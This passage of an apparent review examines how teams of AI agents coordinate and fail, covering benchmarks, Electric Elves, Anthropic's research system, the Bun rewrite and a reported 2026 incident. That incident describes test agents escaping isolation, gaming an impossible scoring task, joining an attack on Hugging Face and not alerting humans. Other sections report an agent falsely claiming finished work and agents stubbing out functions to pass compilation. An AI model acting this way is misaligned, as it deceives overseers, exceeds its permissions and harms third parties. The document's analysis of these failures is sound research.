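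The word can also affect how people judge a machine. In Cooke and colleagues' experiment, crews rated human pilots more highly when they believed the pilots were synthetic, although the crews performed no better. None of these experiments measured whether calling an agent a teammate changes whom people blame when something goes wrong, so they don't test the central claim about responsibility.

Much of the dispute goes away if we separate the two questions. An agent can have a duty to report that it is failing, in the sense that its designer built it to do so, without being responsible for the failure. Klein and colleagues expected that agents might one day be teammates only in the way that a young child or a novice can be. We expect a child who helps in the kitchen to call out when a pan boils over, but we hold the adult responsible if this causes a fire. The comparison supports using the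 teammate model to design communication, as well as Shneiderman's position on responsibility.

Naming a responsible person is not enough if that person can't judge the work. In Ju and Aral's experiment, only people could submit an advertisement, so a person approved every one. But those people wrote less of the text themselves, and the faster an agent works, the less time a person has to check each piece. A false claim could be formally approved without anyone having read it carefully. Office agents that send messages for their users can remove even this formal approval.

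## Experiments on teams of language-model agents

A language model only produces text. A programmer turns it into an agent by wrapping it in ordinary software, which *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) calls the harness. The harness writes a prompt, carries out the action specified in the model's answer, adds the result to the next prompt and repeats. Apart from what the model learned in training, the agent has only the information in the prompt, called its context.

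A team consists of several such loops with separate contexts. An agent learns what a teammate has read or done only if the harness puts that into its context, usually as a message in plain English. The prompts set the agents' roles, such as writing code or reviewing another agent's code. In a central structure, a lead agent hands out the work and combines the results, while in a peer structure the agents settle this among themselves.

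A basic language-model team has no explicit record of team beliefs like the one Tambe's helicopter pilots kept. If one agent promises another that it will edit a file, the promise is only a sentence in their conversation, and no rule makes the agent keep it.

### Two agents, one program

Unlike Davidson and colleagues' mazes, coding tasks let agents check their work by running it. *CooperBench* (Khatua, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) gave pairs of agents 652 coding tasks from 12 open-source libraries in four programming languages. In each task, the two agents had to add different features to the same program. The features were small, averaging 52 changed lines, and they were compatible, since the researchers had written a version of each program that contained all of them and passed every test. But the features affected overlapping code, and in 77% of tasks the researchers' own separate solutions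 conflicted.

Each agent worked on its own copy of the program and saw only the description of its own feature. It could send its partner a message at any time, and the harness added the message to the partner's next prompt. When both had finished, the researchers' software merged the two sets of changes and tested both features. The pair succeeded only if every test passed. The paired agents could run their own copies but not the merged program, so they could learn little from running the code about whether their changes would work together. For comparison, a single agent was assigned both features.

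The percentages below come from Khatua and colleagues' counts of solved tasks.

| Model | One agent, both features | Two agents, one feature each | Share of solo success lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 48% | 28% | 42% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 47% | 26% | 45% |
| MiniMax-M2 | 36% | 14% | 61% |
| Qwen3-Coder | 22% | 13% | 38% |
| Qwen3-Instruct | 6% | 5% | 27% |

Khatua and colleagues give the average loss as 30% in the paper's summary, while in the text they write that pairs running on the leading models succeeded about 25% of the time, around 50% below a single agent. The 30% and 50% are shares of solo success lost, not percentage points, but neither matches the counts closely. The average of the five losses in the table is 43%, and Khatua and colleagues calculated a loss of 41% after giving every level of difficulty equal weight. In the conference version, they changed the wording to "at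 least 30%", which fits all these numbers. So 30% is best read as a lower limit and 50% as a generous rounding for the leading models.

In the conference version, pairs of human developers solved nine out of ten tasks under the same constraints, while agents solved three out of ten. The difficulty of splitting a small job between two workers who can't see each other's work therefore doesn't explain the agents' result. Lack of coding skill doesn't explain it either, because pairs running on the best models failed about half the time even where each agent could implement its own feature alone.

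The pairs could also take more actions. Each agent was limited to 100, so a pair had up to 200 in total. But the single agent saw both descriptions and never had to merge anything. The experiment therefore measures what is lost by dividing a job that one agent could do alone, not how well a pair would handle a job too large for one agent.

In a smaller test with 46 tasks, success fell from 69% with two agents to 47% with three and 30% with four. Part of this fall is expected, because each extra agent adds another feature that has to pass its tests. If features pass independently, a 69% success rate for two features means each passes about 83% of the time, so three would all pass 57% of the time and four 47%. The actual rates were 10 and 17 points lower, which suggests that coordination also became harder.

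### Why messages prevented conflicts but not failures

Khatua and colleagues repeated the experiment without messages. GPT-5 pairs solved 27.9% of tasks with or without messages, and Claude pairs solved 25.9% with them and 27.3% without. But for most models, messages clearly reduced merge conflicts, which occur when two people change the same block of code and the merging software can't automatically choose between the versions.

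One reason is the scoring. If an ordinary merge did not produce a program that passed the tests, the researchers' software kept both agents' lines, and if that failed too, it used a small language model trained to tidy up conflicts. With ordinary merging alone, GPT-5 pairs succeeded in 13.9% of tasks without messages and 20.4% with them. Keeping both agents' lines raised both figures to just under 27%, so the messages mostly prevented conflicts that a simple tool could have repaired. Without that tool, messages would have helped GPT-5 pairs by 6.5 percentage points, although MiniMax pairs gained nothing even then. The paper's conclusion that communication doesn't improve cooperation is therefore a little too broad.

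The other reason is that agents discussed where to make changes but neglected what the changes should do. In one task, both agents had to extend a function that sorts items into groups, such as users by city. The first agent was to add an option, off by default, that makes grouping sensitive to capital letters. The second was to add an option that reverses the order of the groups. They exchanged ten messages with over 3,000 words, mostly about line numbers. To avoid a conflict, the second agent put both options into its version and reported that sensitivity to capitals was on by default. The first agent could have corrected this in one sentence but didn't, and the task failed.

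The prompt may have encouraged this neglect. It included an instruction to prevent merge conflicts and several to agree on specific line ranges, but none to agree on default values or behaviour. It also required a final status report, which may have contributed to the many repetitive updates. Khatua and colleagues had refined the prompt in response to earlier failures and found that better wording brought only small gains. Still, a prompt that emphasised agreement on behaviour as much as on line ranges would be a fairer test of what the models can do.

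Agents spent up to a fifth of their actions on communication. Agents running on Claude repeated themselves in 37% of conversations, compared with only 5% for agents running on GPT-5. Yet for both models, the success rate fell by a similar proportion when agents worked in pairs instead of alone. Repetition wastes effort, but it probably isn't a main cause of failure.

### Broken promises and ignored warnings

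To find out why pairs failed, Khatua and colleagues read 50 failed runs and assigned each a main cause:

- **Expectation (42%).** One agent had clearly said what it was doing, but the other acted as if it weren't.
- **Commitment (32%).** An agent did not do what it had promised, or promised something in a form that its partner couldn't check.
- **Communication (26%).** The agents failed to exchange what they needed to know, for example because one left a direct question unanswered.

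These percentages stand for 21, 16 and 13 runs, so another sample could easily put them in a different order.

They also had GPT-5 classify all failed runs by their visible symptoms, and its labels matched those of human experts in 48 of 50 checked cases. The most common symptoms were duplicated work (33%) and incompatible designs (30%), while broken promises made up less than 4%. The figure for commitment is higher (32%) because that category is wider and because a broken promise can show up as some other symptom, such as incompatible code.

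In one run, an agent promised to add two parameters, `fallback_processor` and `max_batch_size`, to the code that sets up a new object. It later reported, with a tick, that it had added both. The merged program contained only `fallback_processor`, so the tests that used `max_batch_size` failed.

This agent stopped with the work unfinished and reported success, so it breached the duty to persist that comes with a joint commitment. But if it really believed that it had added both parameters, Levesque and colleagues' definition would require it to get its partner to believe this too, which it tried to do. Under that definition, members must share their beliefs about the goal but don't have to check them. For language-model agents, designers need to add a duty to check, for instance by having an agent copy the finished line from the file into its report. Khatua and colleagues recommend something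 similar.

In one case of duplicated work, an agent was adding a pattern for recognising a type of identifier and warned its partner that their changes would conflict if the partner added it too. The partner replied that it would add the complete section, including that pattern. The merged program kept the partner's version, which lacked the curly braces that the identifier needed, and the tests failed. Stanford HAI's *AI Coding Agents Fail at Teamwork* (2026), which retells this exchange, reports that Hao Zhu, one of the lead researchers, had expected models that speak English to coordinate more closely. Instead, their fluency often hid the failures.

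Khatua and colleagues suggest that training may contribute to such failures. Developers train models to be wary of claims they can't verify, since users may try to mislead them, but an agent that can't see its partner's copy has to trust what the partner says is in it. The experiment did not test this hypothesis, which fits some failures better than others. In the last example, the partner had no reason to doubt the warning but didn't act on it.

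Some pairs coordinated well. In one exchange, an agent offered its partner two complete ways to divide the work, and the partner chose the first. In another, an agent announced that it would edit lines 68 to 84, and its partner promised to add its own code only after line 84. Promises this specific leave little room for misunderstanding. They were rare, but they show that the models could coordinate this way without a script.

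### A catalogue of failures

*Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan and colleagues, 2025) studied systems built by other developers, unlike CooperBench, which tests pairs of agents set up by its own researchers. One of these systems was ChatDev, in which agents play the roles of a software company. The researchers read about 150 execution traces, which are full records of what the agents wrote and did, and developed categories of failure as they read. Several annotators then labelled the same traces separately, compared their answers and revised the definitions until they largely agreed.

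The annotators' agreement reached 0.88 on Cohen's kappa, which discounts the agreement that would arise by chance. For example, if two annotators agree on 94% of cases and would agree on 50% by chance, kappa is (0.94 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.88. A kappa this high means that people can apply the definitions consistently. The labels may still not identify the real causes, since annotators who have worked out definitions together may share the same mistakes.

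The result is a list of 14 kinds of failure in three groups. A little over two-fifths of the failures concern how the system is set up. Agents ignore their instructions or roles, repeat steps, lose track of the conversation or don't know when to stop. About a third arise between agents, which withhold information, ignore what others tell them, fail to ask for clarification or act against their own stated reasoning. The rest concern checking, where the team stops too early or a reviewer approves work without testing it properly.

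In one trace, an agent operating a phone's apps for a supervising agent learned the required format for a username but didn't tell the supervisor, which didn't ask. The two kept trying to log in until the supervisor gave up. Tambe's helicopter pilots had made much the same mistake before he gave them STEAM's rules for informing teammates.

The catalogue doesn't show how many of these failures teamwork caused, because an agent working alone can also repeat steps, ignore instructions or stop too early. To find out, researchers would have to run a single agent on the same tasks, as Khatua and colleagues did. The shares also depend on which systems Cemri and colleagues chose, most of which ran on models from 2024 or early 2025.

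### Making agents think about their partners

Agents that fail to take account of what their partners are doing might do better if they are made to think about it first. Kostka and Chudziak (2026) tested this in a simulated city in *Evaluating Theory of Mind and Internal Beliefs in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*. Three agents supplied the city's districts, one with food, one with medicine and one with security. Each district used up 10 units of each resource every turn and lost health when its stock of any resource fell below 20. No agent could see the whole city, so they had to share information.

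The agents worked under four conditions. In the first, each agent wrote down, before acting, what it expected the others to do. In the second, each wrote down its own beliefs about the city, a logic program checked them for contradictions, and the agent could correct them. In the third, the agents did both, and in the fourth they did neither.

Having the models write down their expectations had no consistent effect. GPT-4o kept the districts healthy under all four conditions, which left little room for improvement. Some weaker models often mispredicted their partners' actions, and acting on a wrong prediction can be worse than making none. But the small model Llama 3.1 8B did best when it wrote down only its expectations of others, so weakness alone does not explain the harm.

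Predictions also added little in this set-up because the agents acted in turn and posted their plans where all could read them, so a good teammate could often read what a partner would do. The failures of expectation in CooperBench were different because the agents had received the relevant information but didn't use it. A more useful test would be to ask agents what their partner has just changed and what that means for their own work. It would also need newer models than those in this experiment, which ranged from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

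### Lead agents and peers

*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared a single agent with four kinds of team across different kinds of task. Independent agents worked without talking, and the system combined their answers. In a centralised team, a lead directed the others. In a decentralised team, peers discussed the work. A hybrid team had a lead, but its members could also talk to one another. The researchers kept the tools, prompts and total computing budget the same, and tested 180 combinations of structure, model and task.

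The best structure depended on the task. In financial analysis, where agents can examine different figures at the same time, centralised teams scored 81% higher than a single agent. In web research, decentralised teams scored 9% higher and centralised ones gained almost nothing. In a planning task based on the game Minecraft, every kind of team scored 39% to 70% lower than a single agent. These are relative changes, so an 81% gain would raise a score from 35 to 63.

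The equal budget helps explain the losses, because words an agent uses on messages leave fewer for the task. In financial analysis, several agents can make up for this by working in parallel. In the planning task, each step uses the result of the previous one, so a second agent mostly has to wait or work from outdated information.

Kim and colleagues also estimated that, compared with a single agent, independent agents multiplied errors by 17.2 and centralised teams by 4.4. These figures must refer to errors within a run, since a team can't fail 17 times as many tasks as an agent that already fails many of them. Unlike independent agents, a centralised team has a lead that can read its members' work and catch mistakes before they enter the final answer.

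Teams brought little or no benefit once a single agent solved more than about 45% of tasks. In CooperBench, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored slightly above this level when working alone and did much worse in pairs. The threshold is a statistical estimate from four sets of tasks and may not hold elsewhere.

Adding a lead can also slow a team down. In the CooperBench software's team mode, a lead creates tasks on a shared list and the other agents claim them. In May 2026, CooperBench (2026) reported timings for this mode with one lead and one member. The member typically finished after 2 minutes 12 seconds, but the lead needed another 2 minutes 12 seconds to complete the job. Two peers who shared their code through the version-control program Git worked in parallel, and the slower one finished after about 3 minutes 26 seconds. Without the rules for using the task list, the lead finished sooner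 and accuracy hardly changed. Under those rules, the lead had spent some of its turns reminding the member to mark items as done. Tambe's cautious helicopter team had wasted messages in a similar way.

Another way to centralise a team is to pool what its members see. *CoCoBench* (2026), a test of planning for embodied agents such as robots, found that teams did better when one planner received everyone's information than when each agent planned for itself. Messages between the agents closed only part of the gap. This is consistent with Pynadath and Tambe's proof about free messages, because the proof assumes that members share everything and use it correctly, and language models may do neither. Average success also fell with team size, from 48.8% for two agents to 43.1% for four. The fall was much steeper in CooperBench, so how much an extra agent reduces success depends on the task.

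### Newer models and different harnesses

GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 date from 2025, and their developers have released several stronger models since. *TeamBench* (2026) tested 13 models, most of them newer, on tasks where the harness confined each agent to its own role. Claude Opus 4.7 scored highest both as a team (37.8%) and alone (35.6%). Models that did poorly alone often gained more from working as a team, such as Claude Sonnet 4.6 with 20 points and GPT-5.4 with 15.6. Some models with better solo scores did slightly worse as a team, including GPT-5.4 Mini, which fell by 4.4 points.

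This resembles Kim and colleagues' finding that teams help less when a single agent is already good. But part of the pattern could be chance. A model that has an unlucky solo run will seem to gain from teamwork even if the team has no real advantage. Repeating the solo runs and comparing the gains with the second set of scores would show how much of the pattern remains. TeamBench also gives agents roles that are meant to complement each other, such as planning and checking, while the pairs in CooperBench did the same kind of work side by side.

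*Relic* (Du, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) provides a more direct comparison. On 47 CooperBench tasks, a single agent running on Claude Opus 4.6 solved 26, while a pair of peers in the benchmark's standard set-up solved 13. This drop of half is as large as the one with the older models, so a better model alone had not closed the gap.

Du and colleagues' own system, Relic, solved 28 of the same tasks with the same model. That is more than twice as many as the standard pair solved, but only two more than the single agent, a difference that could easily be luck. In Relic, agents that keep running into the same problem can propose a rule to prevent it. If the team adopts the rule, the harness enforces it. For example, after several integration failures, a team might decide that no agent may merge a change to a shared interface until another agent has reviewed it and current test results are attached.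 The rule applies to whoever holds the role, including an agent that joins later and doesn't know about the earlier failures.

They also tested teams of eight agents on ten larger software projects, using three models. The score is the share of groups of related requirements that the finished program met in full. Tokens are the pieces of text a model reads or writes, and their number is a rough measure of the amount of computing used.

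| Arrangement | Requirement groups met | Tokens per run |
|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 8.2% | 3.4 million |
| Eight agents with peer review | 16.0% | 45.2 million |
| Eight agents, with a scoring formula to choose actions | 14.1% | 4.3 million |
| The same, with Relic's enforced rules | 19.8% | 7.3 million |

In the second row, the team met almost twice as many requirement groups as the single agent but used 13 times as many tokens, so we can't tell whether teamwork or extra computing made the difference. The third row is better evidence for teams, since the team cost only about a quarter more than the single agent. Even so, the researchers built the single agent themselves, and it met very few requirements. A stronger one, built by someone who wanted it to win, might have narrowed the gap. Relic's advantage over the third arrangement comes from a closer comparison, because their harnesses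 differ only in the rules, but Relic used 70% more tokens.

A further experiment by Du and colleagues measured the effect of giving agents rules separately from the effect of enforcing them. New agents, with no memory of earlier work, received rules that another team had developed. The programs they wrote behaved correctly in 25.4% of tests without the rules, 34.6% when the agents had the rules as text, and 41.2% when the harness also enforced them. A joint commitment that exists only in a prompt has the same weakness as an unenforced rule, since an agent can read that it must report a failure and still not do so.

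According to Stanford HAI, the CooperBench researchers think that better prompting won't solve the problem and that developers will have to train models to collaborate. Relic's results suggest that training isn't the only way, because Du and colleagues left the models unchanged. The results also bear on Grosz's claim about patching. Du and colleagues added the ability to work together after the models were trained, but they used a harness made for teamwork, while the failing pairs had only a message channel and a few instructions.

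Relic solved 371 of the 469 CooperBench tasks that Du and colleagues kept, or 79%. They left out the other 183 because they found them to be broken. The rise from about 25% in January 2026 doesn't show that agents learned teamwork within a year, because the tasks, models and harness all changed. If no agent could pass the broken tasks, the January success rates were too low for pairs and single agents alike, but the loss of pairs relative to single agents still stands. The scoring may also differ, since the CooperBench project's later instructions describe testing each agent's own changes, whereas the January experiments tested the merged program. A team's score means little without the score of a single agent that uses the same model, tasks and budget, and a developer who switches to a newer model has to run that comparison again.

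## Case reports from agent teams in real use

Agent teams doing real work face conditions that experiments tend to leave out, such as months of continuous use, users with their own plans, and mistakes that lose people money or embarrass them.

ARCHON, a European project of the early 1990s, put cooperating agents into industrial control rooms. Some companies already had expert systems, which are programs that apply specialists' rules to a narrow job, such as interpreting alarms. *The ARCHON System and its Applications* describes software that let these programs work together without a central controller. The project also produced a method that people used to divide the work among the programs in advance. During operation, the agents decided when to involve one another.

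*Using Archon to develop real-world DAI applications, part 1* reports that two of the Archon systems went into operation at the organisations that had wanted them. One, at the Spanish electricity company Iberdrola, combined seven agents, some of them existing programs and some new (Corera, Laresgoiti and Jennings, *Using Archon, Part 2*, 1996). The other, at the European particle physics laboratory CERN, joined two programs that had previously worked alone, so that each could give the other useful information (Perriolat, Skarek and colleagues, *Using Archon*).

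These programs began cooperating only after they had been built, which counts against a strict reading of Grosz's claim that designers can't add collaboration afterwards. But passing on useful results is a fairly loose kind of cooperation, and Jennings's GRATE agents also managed it until a goal became obsolete. Corera and colleagues list economy, robustness and reliability among ARCHON's benefits. That is the developers' own judgement, but the system has at least proved usable enough for a power company to run it in its control room, which a simulation can't show.

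### Agents that acted for their users

*Electric Elves* (Chalupsky, Gil and colleagues, 2001) describes a system of the same name that gave each member of a research group at the University of Southern California an agent. The agents rescheduled meetings, chose presenters for research meetings, tracked where people were and organised lunches. The system ran around the clock for about seven months in 2000, and its developers were among its users.

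Each agent had to judge when to act for its user and when to ask. At first it learned this from examples of the user's past choices. If it asked and got no answer in time, it acted anyway. Paul Scerri, David Pynadath and Tambe later described four mistakes:

- An agent cancelled its user's meeting with the director of their division, because it had generalised too far from a few examples.
- An agent cancelled the whole group's weekly meeting after its user failed to answer in time.
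- An agent postponed one meeting almost 50 times, by five minutes each time.
- An agent volunteered its user for a presentation that he didn't want to give.

*Towards Adjustable Autonomy for the Real World* (2002) traced such mistakes to treating the choice between acting and asking as a single decision. It replaced that decision with a "transfer-of-control strategy", a planned sequence in which the agent can ask, wait, take back control of the decision, or change the team's arrangements to gain time.

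Suppose a user is late for a three o'clock meeting, and someone has to decide whether it should go ahead without him. His own decision would be worth 10 points to the group and his agent's guess 6. There is a 40% chance that he will answer a message by three. If three o'clock comes and nobody has decided, his colleagues sit waiting until he answers, which costs 8 points. The agent's options then have these average values:

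- Decide alone at once: 6.
- Ask, and wait as long as it takes: 0.4 × 10 + 0.6 × (10 − 8) = 5.2.
- Ask, and decide alone at three if there is no answer: 0.4 × 10 + 0.6 × 6 = 7.6.
- Ask, and if there is no answer by three, postpone the meeting by 15 minutes. If this costs 1 point and gives the user a 50% chance to answer before the agent decides alone, the option is worth 0.4 × 10 + 0.6 × (0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 6 − 1) = 8.2.

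A second postponement would annoy everyone more. If that annoyance took off 3 points, postponing again would be worth 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 6 − 3 = 5 points, less than the 6 from deciding alone, so the agent should stop postponing. These numbers are invented, but the agents made the same kind of calculation, using a Markov decision process to pick the best sequence of actions. An agent that counts the inconvenience to colleagues would not postpone a meeting 50 times. Someone still has to estimate that inconvenience, and people differ in how much they mind being kept waiting.

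Good timing did not solve every problem, and Tambe, Bowring and colleagues (2008) also drew lessons in *Electric Elves* about privacy and the social norms of an office. The agents needed detailed information from people's calendars, and the users were colleagues who had built the system or knew those who had. DARPA, which had funded the research, asked for a version for its own staff. The developers eventually installed one that monitored travel, but Knoblock, Ambite and colleagues (2008) concede in *Beyond the Elves* that things there "did not go exactly as planned".

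In 2001, Chalupsky and colleagues described the technologies that led to the system's success. The two later articles appeared in a 2008 issue of *AI Magazine* (Vol. 29, No. 2), whose editors had asked what researchers could learn from things that went wrong. Few projects publish a second account that covers their failures, so readers of any early report have reason to assume that it omits some problems.

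### A lead agent and its researchers

Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* (2025) describes the team of language-model agents behind the Research feature of the company's Claude chatbot. When a user asks a question, a lead agent plans the search and saves the plan outside its context, in case the context grows too long and has to be truncated. It then starts several subagents, each with its own context and part of the question. They search in parallel and report to the lead agent, which decides whether to start more. Finally, a separate agent adds the citations.

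The subagents communicate only with the lead agent, just as the contractors in Smith's network deal only with their manager. They can't coordinate with one another, and the lead can't redirect them while they work. The lead waits for all of them to finish before it continues.

Most of the early trouble came from how the lead divided the work. Its instructions were often as short as "research the semiconductor shortage". Given that instruction, one subagent studied the car industry's 2021 chip crisis, while two others duplicated each other's work on 2025 supply chains. The lead also sometimes started 50 subagents for a simple question. The developers changed the lead's prompt so that it would give each subagent an objective, an answer format, advice on tools and sources, and clear limits to the task. They also told the lead how much effort to spend, from one agent for a simple fact to more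 than ten for complex research.

To check results, the developers began with about 20 realistic questions and later had a language model grade hundreds of answers. The grader checked whether the claims matched the sources, the answer was complete and the sources were good. Human testers noticed that the agents consistently chose websites written to rank highly in search engines over better sources, such as academic papers. The developers then added advice on judging sources to the prompts.

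On Anthropic's own test, a team of Claude Sonnet 4 subagents led by Claude Opus 4 scored 90.2% higher than Claude Opus 4 alone. The company doesn't give the two scores, so this could mean a rise from 20 to 38 or from 50 to 95. Single agents used about four times as many tokens as an ordinary chat and teams about 15 times as many, so a team used nearly four times as many as one agent. In a separate analysis of a public test of web research, token use alone accounted for 80% of the variation in performance.

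Anthropic concludes that teams work mainly because they help spend enough tokens on a problem. The 90.2% figure therefore doesn't measure what cooperation adds when a team and a single agent use the same number of tokens. Kim and colleagues' comparison with a fixed budget comes closer to measuring that. Separate contexts are also useful in themselves, because they let a system examine more material than fits in one agent's context. Anthropic charges by the token and so has a reason to recommend teams, but it reported their cost plainly and advised against using them for most coding, where the parts of a job depend more on one another.

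### One writer or sixty-four

A day before Anthropic's account appeared, Walden Yan, a founder of Cognition, which sells the coding agent Devin, gave the opposite advice in *Don't Build Multi-Agents* (Yan, 2025). He imagined two agents sharing the work of building a copy of the mobile game Flappy Bird. The first is asked to make the background with its green pipes, but misunderstands and draws scenery in the style of Super Mario. The second makes a bird that looks out of place and doesn't move like the one in the original game. A third agent then has to combine two parts that don't fit.

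The jxnl.co interview *Why Cognition does not use multi-agent systems* (2025) presents Yan's case as a "game of telephone", in which information gets lost each time one agent passes a task to another. Part of his remedy was to share the full record of what an agent has done, rather than just a summary or a single message. But even agents that both know the whole assignment will make small choices, such as a drawing style, without announcing them. Yan therefore recommended that one agent do the work in sequence, so that it can see everything it has already decided.

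Yan gave no measurements. He argued from experience at his company, Cognition, which was selling a product built on the design he recommended. CooperBench later supplied some of the missing evidence, since many of its agent pairs failed in much the way he described.

In April 2026, Yan revisited his advice in *Multi-Agents* (2026), and Cognition announced that Devin now used a few processes with several agents. According to eChai Ventures' *AI agents* (2026), the revised rule allows extra agents to do research or review, as long as only one agent writes.

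Less than a month later, dozens of agents wrote code at once on a much larger project. Bun, a widely used program for running JavaScript, had 535,496 lines of code in the language Zig, not counting comments. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes how agents running on a pre-release version of Claude Fable 5 translated it into another language, Rust, in 11 days. Jarred Sumner, who created Bun, was the only engineer supervising them.

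Sumner made the main decisions before any agent wrote code. He spent about three hours discussing with Claude how each common pattern in Zig should look in Rust, and Claude wrote the answers up as a guide. Other agents listed how long each piece of data had to stay in memory. After a trial with three files, Sumner started on all 1,448. Over the 11 days he ran about 50 workflows, programmed loops that hand tasks to agents. At the peak, 64 agents worked in four copies of the project. For each task, one agent wrote the code, two reviewed it, and another applied the corrections.

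The first attempt went wrong within about two minutes. Agents that shared a copy of the project used version-control commands that set aside or discarded one another's changes. Sumner had the workflow's instructions changed to forbid those commands. Later, while trying to get every part of the program to compile, agents put empty placeholders in place of functions that caused errors. He told the reviewers to reject any workaround that needed a paragraph of explanation, and the problem stopped within hours.

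Instructions didn't work for everything. Some of Bun's tests can use up a computer's memory or network connections, so Sumner used the operating system to limit what each run could consume. The machine still crashed several times. Sumner's experience fits Du and colleagues' finding that enforced rules work better than written ones.

Reviewers saw only the changed code, without the writer's reasoning, and had instructions to assume the code was wrong. In one case they caught code that compiled without errors but would have freed the same memory twice. The main check was Bun's existing test suite, which makes over a million checks on some systems. Sumner merged the new version only when the whole suite passed on all six platforms. He also read much of the code himself, but he can't have read all of it with care, because the million added lines would take almost 12 days without sleep even at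 one line per second.

The new version had 19 known faults that the old one did not, all since fixed. Most came from code that looks the same in both languages but behaves differently. In one example, a line both performed an action and checked its result. The line always ran in Zig, but the Rust compiler leaves its counterpart out of the finished program, so the action was not performed. A reviewer who compares the two versions for similarity can easily miss this kind of fault. Sumner also lists 128 bugs in the old version that the new one fixes.

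The 64 agents succeeded here, while pairs often failed in CooperBench, both because the model was newer and because the task left much less to negotiate. The old program defined what each part should do and the guide defined how to write it, much as CMUnited's soccer players agreed on their formations before a match. The test suite then caught many of the remaining disagreements. Yan's reasoning about unannounced choices therefore holds up better than his rule about a single writer. People building something new, however, usually have neither a finished original nor a complete set of tests.

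The work would have cost about $165,000 at Anthropic's public prices. Sumner thinks three engineers who knew the program well would have needed about a year. Nobody tested that estimate, or tried the job with four agents instead of 64. Anthropic had bought Bun in December 2025, and Sumner states at the start that he works for Anthropic. Outsiders can check some of his claims. Willison (2026) examined his own copy of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding product, and found signs that it was already running on the new version, as Sumner had said. This confirms that Anthropic trusted the result enough to ship it. We don't know how many similar projects failed. Sumner had set aside a week to see whether the idea would work, and he would have had less reason to write about it if it hadn't.

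### Cooperation that nobody planned

In July 2026, while OpenAI was testing its agents' computer security skills, about 1,200 agents that were meant to be isolated from one another found a way to communicate. They exchanged over 70,000 messages and files on a shared message board, and about 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Two researchers from METR, which evaluates AI systems, and one from the research organisation Redwood Research examined the records at OpenAI's offices and reported their findings in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026).

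The agents had separate tasks, but many shared the problem of trying to get a passing score on a task that was unintentionally impossible. A trick that worked for one agent was likely to work for the others, so sharing it could help everyone and usually had little downside. The attack grew out of this search for tricks, as the agents were trying to learn how the test scored them.

Within hours the agents had conventions for naming themselves, asking questions and replying. Not counting files, about 37,000 messages shared information or ideas, 19,000 asked questions or made requests, 7,000 reported results and 4,000 coordinated work. One agent complained of "too many duplicate efforts" and began to hand out jobs. It sent hundreds of assignments, about a tenth of all assignments on the board while it was active. Agents that accepted them often passed parts on to others. Of 30 agents the investigators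 picked at random, nine had received work that traced back to this coordinator.

Some conventions spread by imitation. One agent set up a personal mailbox on the board and announced it, but nobody ever wrote to it. About five hours later, another agent found the main list too crowded and had the same idea, apparently independently. Its correspondents used the mailbox, and other agents then set up their own. One of these later mailboxes eventually collected 124 entries.

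The agents also developed rules for shared property. An item could have an owner, and any agent could call for a "hold" or a "veto". In one team, a file disappeared that only its owner was supposed to change, and the owner didn't respond. A teammate with a copy looked up how the group had handled an earlier case, announced a countdown, and restored the file when nobody objected. The owner later thanked the teammate. In another case, an agent proposed something risky, allowed about 40 seconds for a veto, and went ahead when none came. Holds sometimes failed, and one agent complained that someone had overwritten its work despite its hold.

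After an agent accidentally posted under another agent's name, some agents began to sign their messages cryptographically. At least 19 published the keys needed to check their signatures, and they sent 429 signed messages. However, one recipient acted on a signed message without checking the signature.

Some agents ran experiments for the group that were likely to ruin their own chance of passing. One promised to run such an experiment, then tried to put it off for two hours. Another agent urged it to keep its promise, and the first agent appears to have gone ahead. This looks like the duty that comes with a joint commitment, but the agent also believed it had a poor chance of passing anyway. When a different volunteer fell silent after a risky test, the others grew concerned over the next ten minutes and then warned everyone not to repeat the test.

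Wijk and colleagues had a language model label the motives of 100 agents that joined the attack in its busiest hour. It labeled 97 as interested in the scoring system and only 21 as wanting to help other agents. An agent could get more than one label, and the investigators did not have time to check the labels carefully. Still, common interest seems to explain more of the cooperation than loyalty does.

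The agents did not show the same consideration to the people running the test. Many recognised that the attack was outside their task. The investigators found between three and six agents that considered alerting a human, but none that did so. Agents can keep one another well informed without informing the people they work for, which is part of what safety researchers mean by collusion.

Although the cooperation was unplanned, one researcher told the investigators that the agents had been trained to collaborate in certain cases, a point outside the scope of the investigation. The incident is therefore poor evidence against Grosz, since developers may have built in the ability and just not expected the agents to use it here.

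It is also uncertain how well organised the group was. The records were far too long for the three investigators to read, so they relied heavily on agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the incident. These agents made errors and, Wijk and colleagues warn, may have exaggerated how impressive the coordination was. The investigators believe that the group achieved things that no single agent of similar ability could have, even with a very long time to work, but they had no such agent to compare it with. They also studied only agents that had used the board, out of tens of thousands that OpenAI had launched. Over 90% of the 533 agents active on the board during the attack joined in, but we can't infer from this what a typical agent would do.

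The investigators took no payment from OpenAI and had no product to sell, though OpenAI could remove confidential information from their report. The incident became known because it harmed another company, whereas Anthropic's and Sumner's accounts describe successes, which companies publish to attract customers. If a team does slightly worse than a single agent and its owner quietly switches it off, neither kind of report is likely to cover it.

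## Reviews and research agendas: what carries over to newer AI systems

Language-model teams often fail because an agent doesn't do what it committed to do or doesn't share new information with its teammates. Jennings and Tambe identified both problems in the 1990s. Some multi-agent systems researchers now argue that the builders of language-model teams have ignored earlier results, while others think that language models make many of those results unnecessary.

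### What the critics say is missing

La Malfa, La Malfa and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Miss the Multi-Agent Mark*, made four complaints:

1. Developers train each model alone to answer users, then give it a role, usually in a prompt. Many "teams" only combine separate answers, for instance by majority vote.
2. Designers describe the shared world in text and assume that every participant is a language model, so other kinds of program can't easily take part.
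3. Agents usually take turns or work in parallel under a central program, as when Anthropic's lead agent waits for all its subagents to finish. In many real systems, new data can reach an agent while it is still busy with the last batch. La Malfa and colleagues found only 22 papers that explicitly dealt with agents acting on their own schedules. For comparison, they cite a list of over 1,400 papers on language-model agents.
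4. Researchers claim that complex group behaviour "emerges" but rarely measure it. Of more than 60 papers that mentioned such behaviour, only a few defined a clear measure, and most just described the most striking episodes.

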